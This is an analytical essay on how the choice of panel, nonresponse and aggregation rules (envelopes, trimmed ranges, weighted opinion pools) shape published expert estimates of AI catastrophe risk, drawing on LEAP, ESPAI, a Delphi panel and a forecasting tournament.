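In LEAP's ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. For 2050, the medians were 1% and 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the scale of a catastrophe, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to safeguards first.

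In the 2022 tournament, which used nearly the same definition of catastrophe, the AI specialists' median for 2100 was 12% without any assumption about the pace of progress. LEAP's experts gave a slightly lower median even when told to assume rapid progress, and a much lower one when told to assume slow progress. Their estimates were lower even though AI had improved faster than forecasters predicted for several years. The most likely explanation is that different kinds of experts answered. The tournament's experts had volunteered for a contest about threats to humanity, while LEAP finds many of its economists and computer scientists by counting citations. The comparison isn't perfect, because experts may answer differently when they are first given a description of the future.

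LEAP's two figures could be merged by weighting them by how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is, but the 23% from the first survey can't serve as that weight. The survey asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Someone could be 90% sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. It corrected its wording after a reader raised the problem in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project.

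The experts' median probability for the smaller harm event by 2050 was 62%, below the superforecasters' 70%. If worried people had joined the panel and pushed up the experts' figure, one would expect it to be the higher of the two. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to start with an AI error in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack, and a person can expect either without believing that machines will take over.

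Carelessness doesn't obviously explain the public's much lower figure of 35%. After the first three surveys, the institute split 832 members of its public sample into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, based on their accuracy in another project. Neither half consistently expected more progress from AI than the other.

Results by type of expert are available for those first three surveys. The institute compared every pair of communities on 68 forecasts and found statistically significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical, and industry staff were not noticeably more excited. With only 68 to 119 people in each community, the comparisons could have missed modest differences. None of them was about catastrophe, and economists and engineers who agree about driverless taxis may still disagree about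 whether AI could kill 800 million people. For the survey on major risks, the institute's published highlights give one median for all experts together.

### A panel of people who work on AI risk

Saeri and colleagues took a narrower approach in their study of 272 experts, published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds. The aim is to let people learn from good arguments without deferring to whoever is most senior. The method also clears up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

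The first round took place in September 2025. In the October and November rounds, panel members saw charts of the group's earlier answers and anonymous explanations, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 who joined, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The researchers pre-filled each person's previous answers, so anyone who changed nothing kept the same estimate. This saves effort and probably reduces dropout, but it may also make people less likely to reconsider. The charts, on the other hand, can draw people towards the middle even if nobody has given them a reason to move.

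The team recruited members by emailing people from a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, and by asking participants to nominate colleagues. It invited 826 people in these two ways, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 members, 40% of the panel, presumably came through a public self-nomination form or through outreach in professional networks. Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it, so the panel as a whole has no response rate.

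The panel's mean probabilities of catastrophic harm within five years, on the team's broad definition, were high.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with safeguards, no risk had an estimated chance of catastrophe below 5%. The answer format may partly explain this. For each risk, respondents divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea might give each level 20 points, and thus give catastrophe a 20% chance. Only two risks in the table are above 20%, and only slightly. The published figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise well above the typical answer.

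The team calculated a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This covers only chance variation, not selection.

### When eligibility depends on working on risk

Participants in the study needed either two years in a relevant role or three research contributions on AI governance and risk, which made some self-selection unavoidable. Jobs at AI laboratories, safety or governance organisations, government AI agencies and think tanks counted as relevant, but university posts counted only if they focused on AI governance or risk.

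Suppose one computer science professor believes that the dangers of AI are exaggerated, has never written about them, and works on image recognition. Another became alarmed five years ago and has published three papers on AI governance. Only the second can join the panel, and following up with people who don't reply wouldn't correct this bias, because the first professor was never invited.

Selection continued after that, because people who care about a risk are more likely to fill in a public form about it. Panel members then rated the severity only of risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, which left between 34 and 163 raters for each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both steps may have raised the estimates.

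Modest selection at several steps can combine into a large bias. Suppose that researchers who give a particular risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe are twice as likely as other researchers to work on AI risk, twice as likely to join the panel once eligible, and twice as likely to choose that risk to rate. They are then eight times as likely to end up rating it. If they make up half of the raters, they would make up only 11% of all researchers. The factors of two are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

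The rules also admit people who work on AI risk but don't fear extinction. A lawyer who studies discrimination by hiring software would qualify, and so would a critic with three papers arguing that talk of doom is a distraction. The panel's concerns were quite varied. When everyone picked three main concerns from the full list, only 27% chose the most popular one, cyberattacks and weapons.

The same question offers a check on whether people exaggerate the risks they know best. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the whole panel's concerns, but only twentieth in severity as rated by those who claimed expertise in it. If specialists always exaggerated the risks in their own subject, we would expect it to rank higher in their ratings than in the panel's concerns. This is weak evidence, because a risk can cause concern by being common rather than severe.

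The rules also make sense, because people who have spent years investigating cyberattacks know things about them that a machine-learning professor does not. But worry brought many of these investigators to the subject, and as with safety researchers, we can't tell from the estimates alone how much reflects that worry and how much reflects what they know.

The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members were from Europe or North America. A more even spread wouldn't necessarily lower the estimates, since ESPAI respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median than the rest. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff joined the panel. Two people out of 272 could hardly have changed the averages.

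### Interviews and a foreign-policy panel

Smaller panels show even more plainly how recruiting experts affects the opinions a study collects. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss whether AI will start to improve itself in an accelerating loop, and interviewed the 25 (14%) who accepted.

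They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came from personal recommendations and contacts made through a training programme in AI safety. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is unsurprising in a group chosen largely because its members had worked on or thought about the idea, and it doesn't suggest that 80% of AI researchers would agree. (The searches also looked for critics of the idea, so the group was not made up only of believers.)

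The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers from leading laboratories. Nine of the 25 interviewees were academics, and eleven worked or had worked at a leading laboratory. Interviews with fifteen academics and five laboratory researchers would have given a more sceptical overall impression. LEAP's much larger communities showed no such divide, but its early questions were about measurable progress by particular dates. People can agree about that and still disagree about whether growth will eventually become explosive.

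Surveying a different profession can change the subject as well as the answers. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* gives neither a selection method nor a response rate. The respondents' top concerns included disruption to jobs, the erosion of democracy, and AI companies gaining control over their regulators. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change in how governments handle the technology. This doesn't measure how likely they thought such an accident was, since a respondent who thought it improbable would still choose that answer if they thought political change was even less probable without one.

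### Who sets the proportions

Quotas guarantee that a panel includes groups that an open survey would miss or that other respondents would outnumber. If the institute had put all its names in one pool and counted every reply equally, policy specialists would have had the most influence because they were the most willing to take part. But somebody has to decide how much each profession should count, and there is no correct figure. LEAP's equal quarters are a reasonable convention, but they don't reflect how many economists and engineers there are, or how much each group knows about catastrophe.

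As a made-up example, suppose 45% of computer scientists, 55% of industry staff, 25% of economists and 70% of policy specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. The share of a mixed panel giving that answer would then depend on how many of each group were invited.

| Make-up of the panel | Share at 5% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal quarters | 49% | Below 5% |
| In proportion to LEAP's 339 experts | 52% | At least 5% |
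| In proportion to LEAP's invitations (36% industry, 16% policy) | 48% | Below 5% |
| Three equal groups, without economists | 57% | At least 5% |
| Five equal groups, adding safety researchers, 90% of whom give 5% or more | 57% | At least 5% |

In the example, the median can fall above or below 5% depending on the panel's make-up, even though nobody changes their mind. Adding or removing a whole profession moves the share by eight points, while adjusting the proportions of the four groups moves it by only a few. The decision that most deserves scrutiny is therefore which groups the organisers thought to invite, though it usually gets less attention than the weights.

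Surveys with open sampling frames also favour some fields over others. A survey of people who publish at machine-learning conferences gives machine-learning researchers nearly all of the influence and economists almost none, which is in effect a quota, though nobody had to justify it. But the organisers of a panel could, in principle, keep changing the categories until the median looked sensible, which the organisers of an open survey can't do because they don't choose among the people on the list. Publishing a panel's categories and weights before collecting any answers would remove most of that risk.

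Quotas can also hide nonresponse. If too few industry staff accept, an organiser can keep sending invitations until the quota is full, but the industry experts on the panel still all come from the small minority who accepted. Unless the organiser reports the size of the list, the panel will look more representative than it is. LEAP's organisers do report it, and they needed 1,640 names to find 57 participants.

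The simplest way to address disputes over the mix of specialists is to publish each group's results separately. Readers who think economists know nothing about AI catastrophe could then exclude them, and readers who trust them more than engineers could give them more weight. The choice of quotas wouldn't matter much unless this reweighting changed the estimate a lot, in which case a single median for "experts" would omit the differences between groups, the most useful part of the result.

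## How each sampling choice moves the bounds

Publishing each group's results separately gives readers several numbers but no rule for combining them. The medians of five of the groups covered so far range from 0.38% to 25%. The lower bound comes from counting superforecasters as experts, and the upper bound from counting safety leaders. Nonresponse in the ESPAI, the bias people have argued about most, usually doesn't change either bound.

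### Four rules for building the set

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that many writers want a credal set to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, but that the definition doesn't require this.

Making the set of opinions convex, by adding every weighted average of them, doesn't change the bounds on a single event, because any average of 2% and 20% lies between them. It can matter for two events together. Suppose two people both think that nuclear war and AI catastrophe are independent. One gives each event 10% and the other gives each 50%, so their probabilities for both events are 1% and 25%. The equal-weight average gives each event 30% and both together 13%. Independence would require 9%, so the average contradicts a belief that both people hold.

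An analyst with a pile of survey answers has four main options.

| Rule | Bounds | Who can move a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Individual envelope | Lowest and highest estimate anyone gave | A single respondent |
| Envelope of group medians | Lowest and highest group median | Whoever decides what counts as a group |
| Trimmed range | For example, the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates | Whichever group supplies the most people |
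| Averages with open weights | Lowest and highest weighted average of the group medians | Whoever limits the weights |

The last rule starts from what statisticians call the linear opinion pool, which *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines as a weighted mean of people's probabilities, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The analyst declines to choose the weights and keeps every average they could produce. If one group may receive all the weight, the bounds are the same as for the envelope of group medians. If each of $G$ groups, with medians $m_1, \dots, m_G$, must receive at least a share $\delta$, the lower bound is

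$$\underline{P} = (1 - G\delta)\min_g m_g + \delta \sum_g m_g$$

and the upper bound replaces the minimum with the maximum. The smallest average comes from giving every group its compulsory share and the lowest group everything left over.

### The case for keeping the whole range

Unlike an envelope, an average of expert estimates can depend on whether it is taken before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose one expert puts catastrophe at 2% and another at 20%, and both then hear news they consider five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Averaging first gives 11%, which the news raises to 38%. If each expert updates first, they reach 9% and 56%, and the average is 32%.

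A logarithmic pool, which for a single event averages the logarithms of the odds, avoids this problem but has another. If two disasters can't both happen, pooling the experts' probabilities for each and adding the results gives a different figure from pooling their probabilities that one or the other happens. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula avoids both problems. It also reports a reply from several statisticians, who argued that a pooled estimate is nobody's belief and so needn't follow the rules for one person's beliefs.

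An envelope passes both tests as long as the analyst keeps each person's probabilities together. In the example, the range of 2% to 20% becomes 9% to 56% whether the experts update before or after the analyst combines their probabilities. For the two disasters, the analyst adds each person's probabilities and takes the lowest and highest totals.

The choice of average strongly affects the estimate. When the 2022 tournament's non-zero answers on extinction from AI are expressed as yearly risks, their arithmetic mean is 0.12% and their geometric mean is 0.0055%, about 22 times lower. The superforecasters' and AI specialists' medians differ by a smaller factor.

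There is also a philosophical argument for the envelope. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) describes work that combines precise opinions into their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them all, on the grounds that imprecise probabilities are a better model of rational consensus. A superforecaster at 0.4% and a safety researcher at 25% can both accept that their dispute concerns the numbers between those two, but neither has any reason to accept the midpoint, 12.7%.

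### The case against it

An envelope ignores how many people hold each view. In an example from *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018), one source puts an event's probability just above 0, a second puts it just below 1, and all the others agree on some figure in between. The convex hull of these estimates covers almost everything from 0 to 1, nearly the same range as if nobody had offered an opinion.

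An envelope of bare probabilities also discards information about who deserves attention. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a Mr X asks two professors he has never met whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes that last possibility seriously, Mr X should give him no weight on the question of residence either. If Mr X had asked only about residence, he would have had no reason to prefer one professor to the other.

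Some of the tournament's respondents seem to have given incoherent answers. One participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Such answers can directly set the bounds of an individual envelope.

An envelope can also be too narrow. Suppose everybody starts at 1%, and two investigators then find separate pieces of evidence, each of which on its own raises the probability to 10%. Someone who learned of both findings should be at about 55%, but the envelope of the two investigators' opinions is just 10%. This probably matters less for AI catastrophe, because the people in these surveys have mostly read the same arguments, which shouldn't be counted twice.

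### Three properties of the bounds

**Adding a person either widens an individual envelope or leaves it unchanged.** Suppose the current lowest and highest estimates are $a$ and $b$, and a new person gives $x$. The new lower bound is the smaller of $a$ and $x$, which can't exceed $a$. The new upper bound is the larger of $b$ and $x$, which can't be less than $b$. So a team can't narrow the range by surveying more people.

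**Adding people can widen or narrow a trimmed range, and raise or lower a group median.** The median and each end of the range are set by the share of people who answer below them, so newcomers with lower answers can lower them and newcomers with higher answers can raise them. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60%. Cutting a tenth of the answers from each end leaves a range of 1% to 20%. If ten more people join and all answer 5%, two answers are cut from each end and the range narrows to 2% to 15%. If five of the newcomers instead answer 0% and five answer 60%, the range widens to 0% to 60%. Similarly, a group that answers 1, 5 and 20% has a median of 5%. Adding someone who answers 1% lowers it to 3%, while adding someone who answers 40% instead raises it to 12.5%.

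**Larger samples tend to have a wider range of estimates.** Let $F(t)$ be the share of a population whose estimates are at or below $t$. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen people all fall at or below $t$ is $F(t)^n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows unless nobody in the population is above $t$. If 2% of people would answer above 90%, a sample of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, a sample of 59 has a 70% chance, and a sample of 500 is practically certain to include one. The same reasoning applies to the lowest estimates.

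The width of an individual envelope depends partly on sample size. If people's estimates are all different, the highest of $n$ random answers falls on average at the population's $n/(n+1)$ quantile. That is around the 97th percentile for the tournament's 29 AI specialists and the 99.9th for the 1,321 people who answered the ESPAI's first extinction question. The ESPAI would therefore look more divided even if the two populations held identical views. To compare them fairly, an analyst could repeatedly draw 29 ESPAI answers at random and average the resulting bounds.

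### Individual envelopes are almost uninformative

Estimates in the tournament of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from zero to about 92%. Leaving out the seven zeros raises the lower bound to only about one in 100 billion. Restricting the sample to superforecasters and the period to 2030 still leaves a wide range. The median estimate was 0.0001% and the highest was 10%, which is 100,000 times larger.

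The safety leaders' envelope, 5% to 95%, is hardly better, because it doesn't settle any decision that depends on whether the risk is above 10%, 20% or 50%. Its lower bound could be useful to a government that would act at 3%, since all 59 were above that, but it depends on who was invited. Adding a single ESPAI respondent who answered 0% would lower it to 0%.

Grace says she wouldn't be surprised if many of the ESPAI's 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She correctly points out that this would not change the median and would barely change the mean. But the lower bound of an individual envelope is the smallest answer anyone gave, so one respondent's choice between 1% and 0.0001% can change it ten-thousandfold.

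Trimming narrows the bounds only somewhat. The middle 90% of the tournament's non-zero answers still range from about 0.0001% to 37%, and the middle 90% of answers to the ESPAI's first extinction question range from 0% to 70%. On the ESPAI's general question about long-run outcomes, Grace and colleagues report that one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%, so cutting the top tenth of answers would put the upper bound at about 25%.

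Trimming a pool of several groups also favours the largest group. If an analyst combined the 59 safety leaders with the 2,704 people who answered the general question, the leaders would be 2% of the pool. A rule that cuts a tenth from each end could remove them all. An analyst who wants small groups to count has to summarise each group before combining them.

### The group medians side by side

The table below uses the medians reported in earlier sections. The target event is that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with no assumption about how fast AI progresses. Bold type marks each mismatch with that target.

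| Group | Median | Outcome | Deadline | Cause | Condition | Likely error for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | **Extinction only** | 2100 | AI | None | Too low |
| Nuclear and biological specialists, 2022 | 2% | **Extinction only** | 2100 | AI | None | Too low |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | **Extinction only** | 2100 | AI | None | Too low |
| Published researchers, ESPAI 2023 | 5% | Extinction or disempowerment | **100 years** | AI | None | Slightly too high |
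| Safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | Extinction or disempowerment | 2100 | **Any** | None | Too high |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% or 10% | **Over 10% of humanity dead within five years** | 2100 | AI | **Slow or rapid AI progress** | Either way |

No row matches in every respect, and the surveys were up to four years apart. These mismatches probably widen the range by making the lowest figure too low for the target event and the highest too high.

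A few of these features can be matched. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, and the safety leaders' figure, which also covers any cause, was 25%. Comparing these figures gives a ratio of 25 instead of 66.

Matching the ESPAI's longer horizon has a bigger effect. Hadshar reports that the survey that followed the tournament asked respondents to assume that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. Their median probabilities of human extinction by 2200 were 3% among superforecasters and 7% among AI specialists. The superforecasters' figure is about 13 times their earlier 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, which is a larger change in the lower bound than any decision about whom to include in the table produces. The increase reflects the assumption about AI and a wider set of causes of extinction as well as the later deadline.

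A looser definition of catastrophe can also raise the upper bound. The higher of the two tournament medians for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues, who define catastrophe much more broadly, report a mean of 21.5% for their panel's top-rated risk. Including that estimate would raise the upper bound 61-fold.

### Which choice moves which bound

The calculations below exclude the LEAP experts because both of their figures depend on an assumption about AI progress. Any weighted average of the two figures would fall between 2% and 10%, well inside the range.

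| Choice | Bounds | Change in the lower bound | Change in the upper bound | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 0.38%–25% | – | – | 66 |
| Remove safety leaders | 0.38%–5% | None | Down 20 points, to a fifth | 13 |
| Remove superforecasters | 2%–25% | Up 1.6 points, 5.3 times higher | None | 12.5 |
| Remove both | 2%–5% | Up 1.6 points, 5.3 times higher | Down 20 points, to a fifth | 2.5 |
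| Merge the two kinds of tournament specialist | 0.38%–25% | None | None | 66 |
| Threefold selection in the ESPAI, starting at 10% | 0.38%–25% | Probably none | None | 66 |
| Threefold selection in the ESPAI, starting near zero | 0.1%–25% | Down 0.3 points, to about a quarter | None | About 250 |

Removing the safety leaders lowers the upper bound about fivefold, and removing the superforecasters raises the lower bound by almost the same ratio. In percentage points, the first change is 12 times as large. An insurer who multiplies the probability by a loss needs the change in percentage points. For a government that acts once the probability reaches a threshold, the choice that matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, removing the superforecasters leaves only medians that favour acting, because they are all at least 2%. If it is 10%, removing the safety leaders leaves only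 medians that favour not acting.

The choice of group to represent "forecasters with good records" matters as much as the choice to include such forecasters. Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team with higher estimates than the average superforecaster, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, based on 13 forecasters. If Samotsvety had replaced the tournament's superforecasters, the range would have been 2% to 25%. Hadshar's list of published forecasts includes one author's figure of 0.0005% for 2120, so counting single authors as groups would cut the lower bound by a factor of 760.

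#### Splitting experts by field

Dividing a group into smaller ones can widen the envelope of group medians but can't narrow it. Suppose a group is split in two, and the higher of the two medians is $M$. At least half of the estimates in each part are at or below $M$, so the same is true of the whole group, and its median can't be above $M$. By the same argument, it can't be below the lower of the two medians.

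Merging the tournament's AI specialists with its nuclear and biological specialists would give a median between 2% and 3%, too far from either bound to move it while superforecasters and safety leaders are in the table. Without the superforecasters, the specialists would set the lower bound, at 2% if they count as two groups but possibly as high as 3% if they count as one. The ESPAI's academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so splitting them would not move the bounds. Splitting the ESPAI's respondents by region would double the upper bound if the safety leaders were excluded, because researchers who had studied in Asia gave 10%.

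#### A threefold selection ratio in the ESPAI

Of those who answered the ESPAI's hundred-year question, 41% put the risk at 10% or more. If such researchers were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the population's median would be at about the respondents' 36th percentile. Grace and colleagues don't publish that percentile, but they report an interquartile range of 19.9 points, which fits quartiles of about 0.1% and 20%. The corrected median would therefore be between 0.1% and 5%, and probably at least 1%, which seems to be the lower quartile for the version of the question without a deadline.

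A corrected median of 1% or 2% would be a big change for anyone who quotes the ESPAI, but it wouldn't move the bounds, because superforecasters' estimates would still be lower and safety leaders' estimates would still be higher.

Nonresponse changes the lower bound only if the people who don't reply are those who find the whole subject absurd. If researchers with estimates of about 0.1% or less were a third as likely to reply as the rest, the corrected median would be the respondents' lower quartile, and the ESPAI's estimate would replace the superforecasters' as the lower bound. If researchers with high estimates were instead a third as likely to reply, the corrected median could be as high as the respondents' upper quartile, 20%, which is still below the safety leaders' 25%.

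Nonresponse matters more once the safety leaders are excluded, because the ESPAI's 5% then sets the upper bound. Correcting that figure for nonresponse could lower the bound to 3%, where the AI specialists' estimate would set it instead.

A trimmed range of the ESPAI's own answers is also more exposed to nonresponse bias. On the general question, 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. If people who would give such answers were again three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the population's 90th percentile would be at about the respondents' 78th, and the upper end of the range would fall from about 25% to between 10% and 25%.

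#### Averages with limited weights

If each of the five groups must receive at least a tenth of the weight, the weighted averages range from 3.7% to 16%. The lower bound rises almost tenfold from 0.38%, mainly because the safety leaders' required tenth alone contributes 2.5 percentage points. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives a range of 1.1% to 9.6%.

Splitting a group matters here even when it doesn't change the envelope, because each new group must be given its own share of the weight. Leaving out the nuclear and biological specialists, for example, would raise the upper bound of the linear averages from 16% to 18%, because more weight could go to the safety leaders.

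Accuracy scores don't yet narrow the weights, because the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate.

### Dropping a group fixes a bound

An analyst who excludes the safety leaders is choosing to set the upper bound in the table at 5%, without having learned anything about the risk that rules out 25%. The exclusion may look like a correction for bias because most of these leaders took up the work out of concern.

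The rule is also hard to apply consistently, because selection could have shifted the answers of the tournament's specialists and superforecasters too. An analyst who dropped every such group would be left with the published researchers at most. The range would then shrink to a single number, 5%, from a survey that 85% of those invited didn't answer, and it would look precise only because the analyst had dropped the groups that disagreed.

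Keeping every group isn't neutral either, since an organiser can recruit a group with any view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from spring 2023 that recruited 11 people because they were sceptical about AI risk and 11 because they were concerned. The median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and 20% among the concerned group. This design was sensible for finding out why people disagree, but a credal set of 0.12% to 20% would mostly reflect whom the institute chose to recruit.

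Adjusting a self-selected group's estimates is a reasonable middle course. Under the simple entry model described earlier, correcting for self-selection lowers the leaders' median from 25% to about 14%. The upper bound could then be 25%, 14% or 5%, depending on whether the analyst keeps the leaders' estimates as they are, adjusts them or drops them. Nobody has tested the entry model, so the 14% figure is no better established than the other two. But readers can see and change the assumption behind it, which they can't do when the analyst drops the group, even though that choice assumes just as much.

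### Two kinds of interval

A range of group medians, such as 0.38% to 25%, describes imprecision about the risk itself, which remains even when the experts' beliefs are perfectly known. It is easy to mistake for a margin of error, which describes uncertainty about what a population of experts believes and narrows with better sampling.

The ESPAI's first extinction question shows the difference. It was answered by 149 people in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023. The standard error of the mean, which measures how far the sample's average is likely to be from the population's, fell from 1.8 points to 0.6. But the standard deviation of the answers was 22 points in 2022 and 23 in 2023, and the gap between the quartiles was 19 points in both years. The larger sample gave a much more precise estimate of the average opinion, but researchers disagreed as much as before. Grace and colleagues make the same point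 about their forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task. The confidence interval shrank in 2023 because the sample was larger, and they warn against taking this as a sign that predictions had converged.

A third kind of uncertainty is each expert's own. Someone forecasting next year's electricity use can express it by giving a range instead of one number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from this uncertainty within individuals, and about half from disagreement between them. For quantities like these, an envelope built from experts' middle estimates would miss roughly half of the spread. For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, an expert's probability already expresses their uncertainty about what will happen, but not how confident they are in that number.

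Uncertainty about one group's median can widen the range across groups. Without superforecasters and safety leaders, the group medians run from 2% to 5%, a ratio of 2.5 between the ends. But only 29 AI specialists answered, and the plausible range for their median is 0.5% to 10%. Including that uncertainty widens the overall range to 0.5% to 10%, a ratio of 20. A bigger sample of AI specialists would shrink this part of the uncertainty.

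Better sampling could narrow the gap between groups too, if part of it comes from who replied. If every invited researcher had answered the ESPAI and the median had been 3%, published researchers and the tournament's AI specialists would agree. Better sampling could also widen the gap by revealing a group with more extreme views than anyone in the table. Sampling can't resolve a disagreement between people who have all answered; that takes evidence or arguments about AI that change their minds.

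A report of expert opinion can give both intervals as long as it keeps them apart and names the groups at each end.

| What the figure describes | Result | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ESPAI respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 38%, plus or minus 2 points | More respondents |
| The same share among everyone invited, if concerned researchers were one to two times as likely to reply | 23% to 38% | A higher response rate, or a follow-up of nonrespondents |
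| Group medians for AI catastrophe, on imperfectly matched questions | 0.38% (superforecasters) to 25% (safety leaders) | The same question for every group, then evidence about the risk |
| The same medians without the lowest and highest groups | 2% to 5% | As above, with more specialists |

The last row shows how much depends on two groups. A newspaper could report in one sentence that the typical published researcher who replied put the risk at 5%, while the groups surveyed ranged from below 1% to 25%. Writing "5%, plus or minus 2 points" would treat the sampling error for a share of respondents as the uncertainty in a probability of catastrophe, and would suggest that experts had nearly settled the question.
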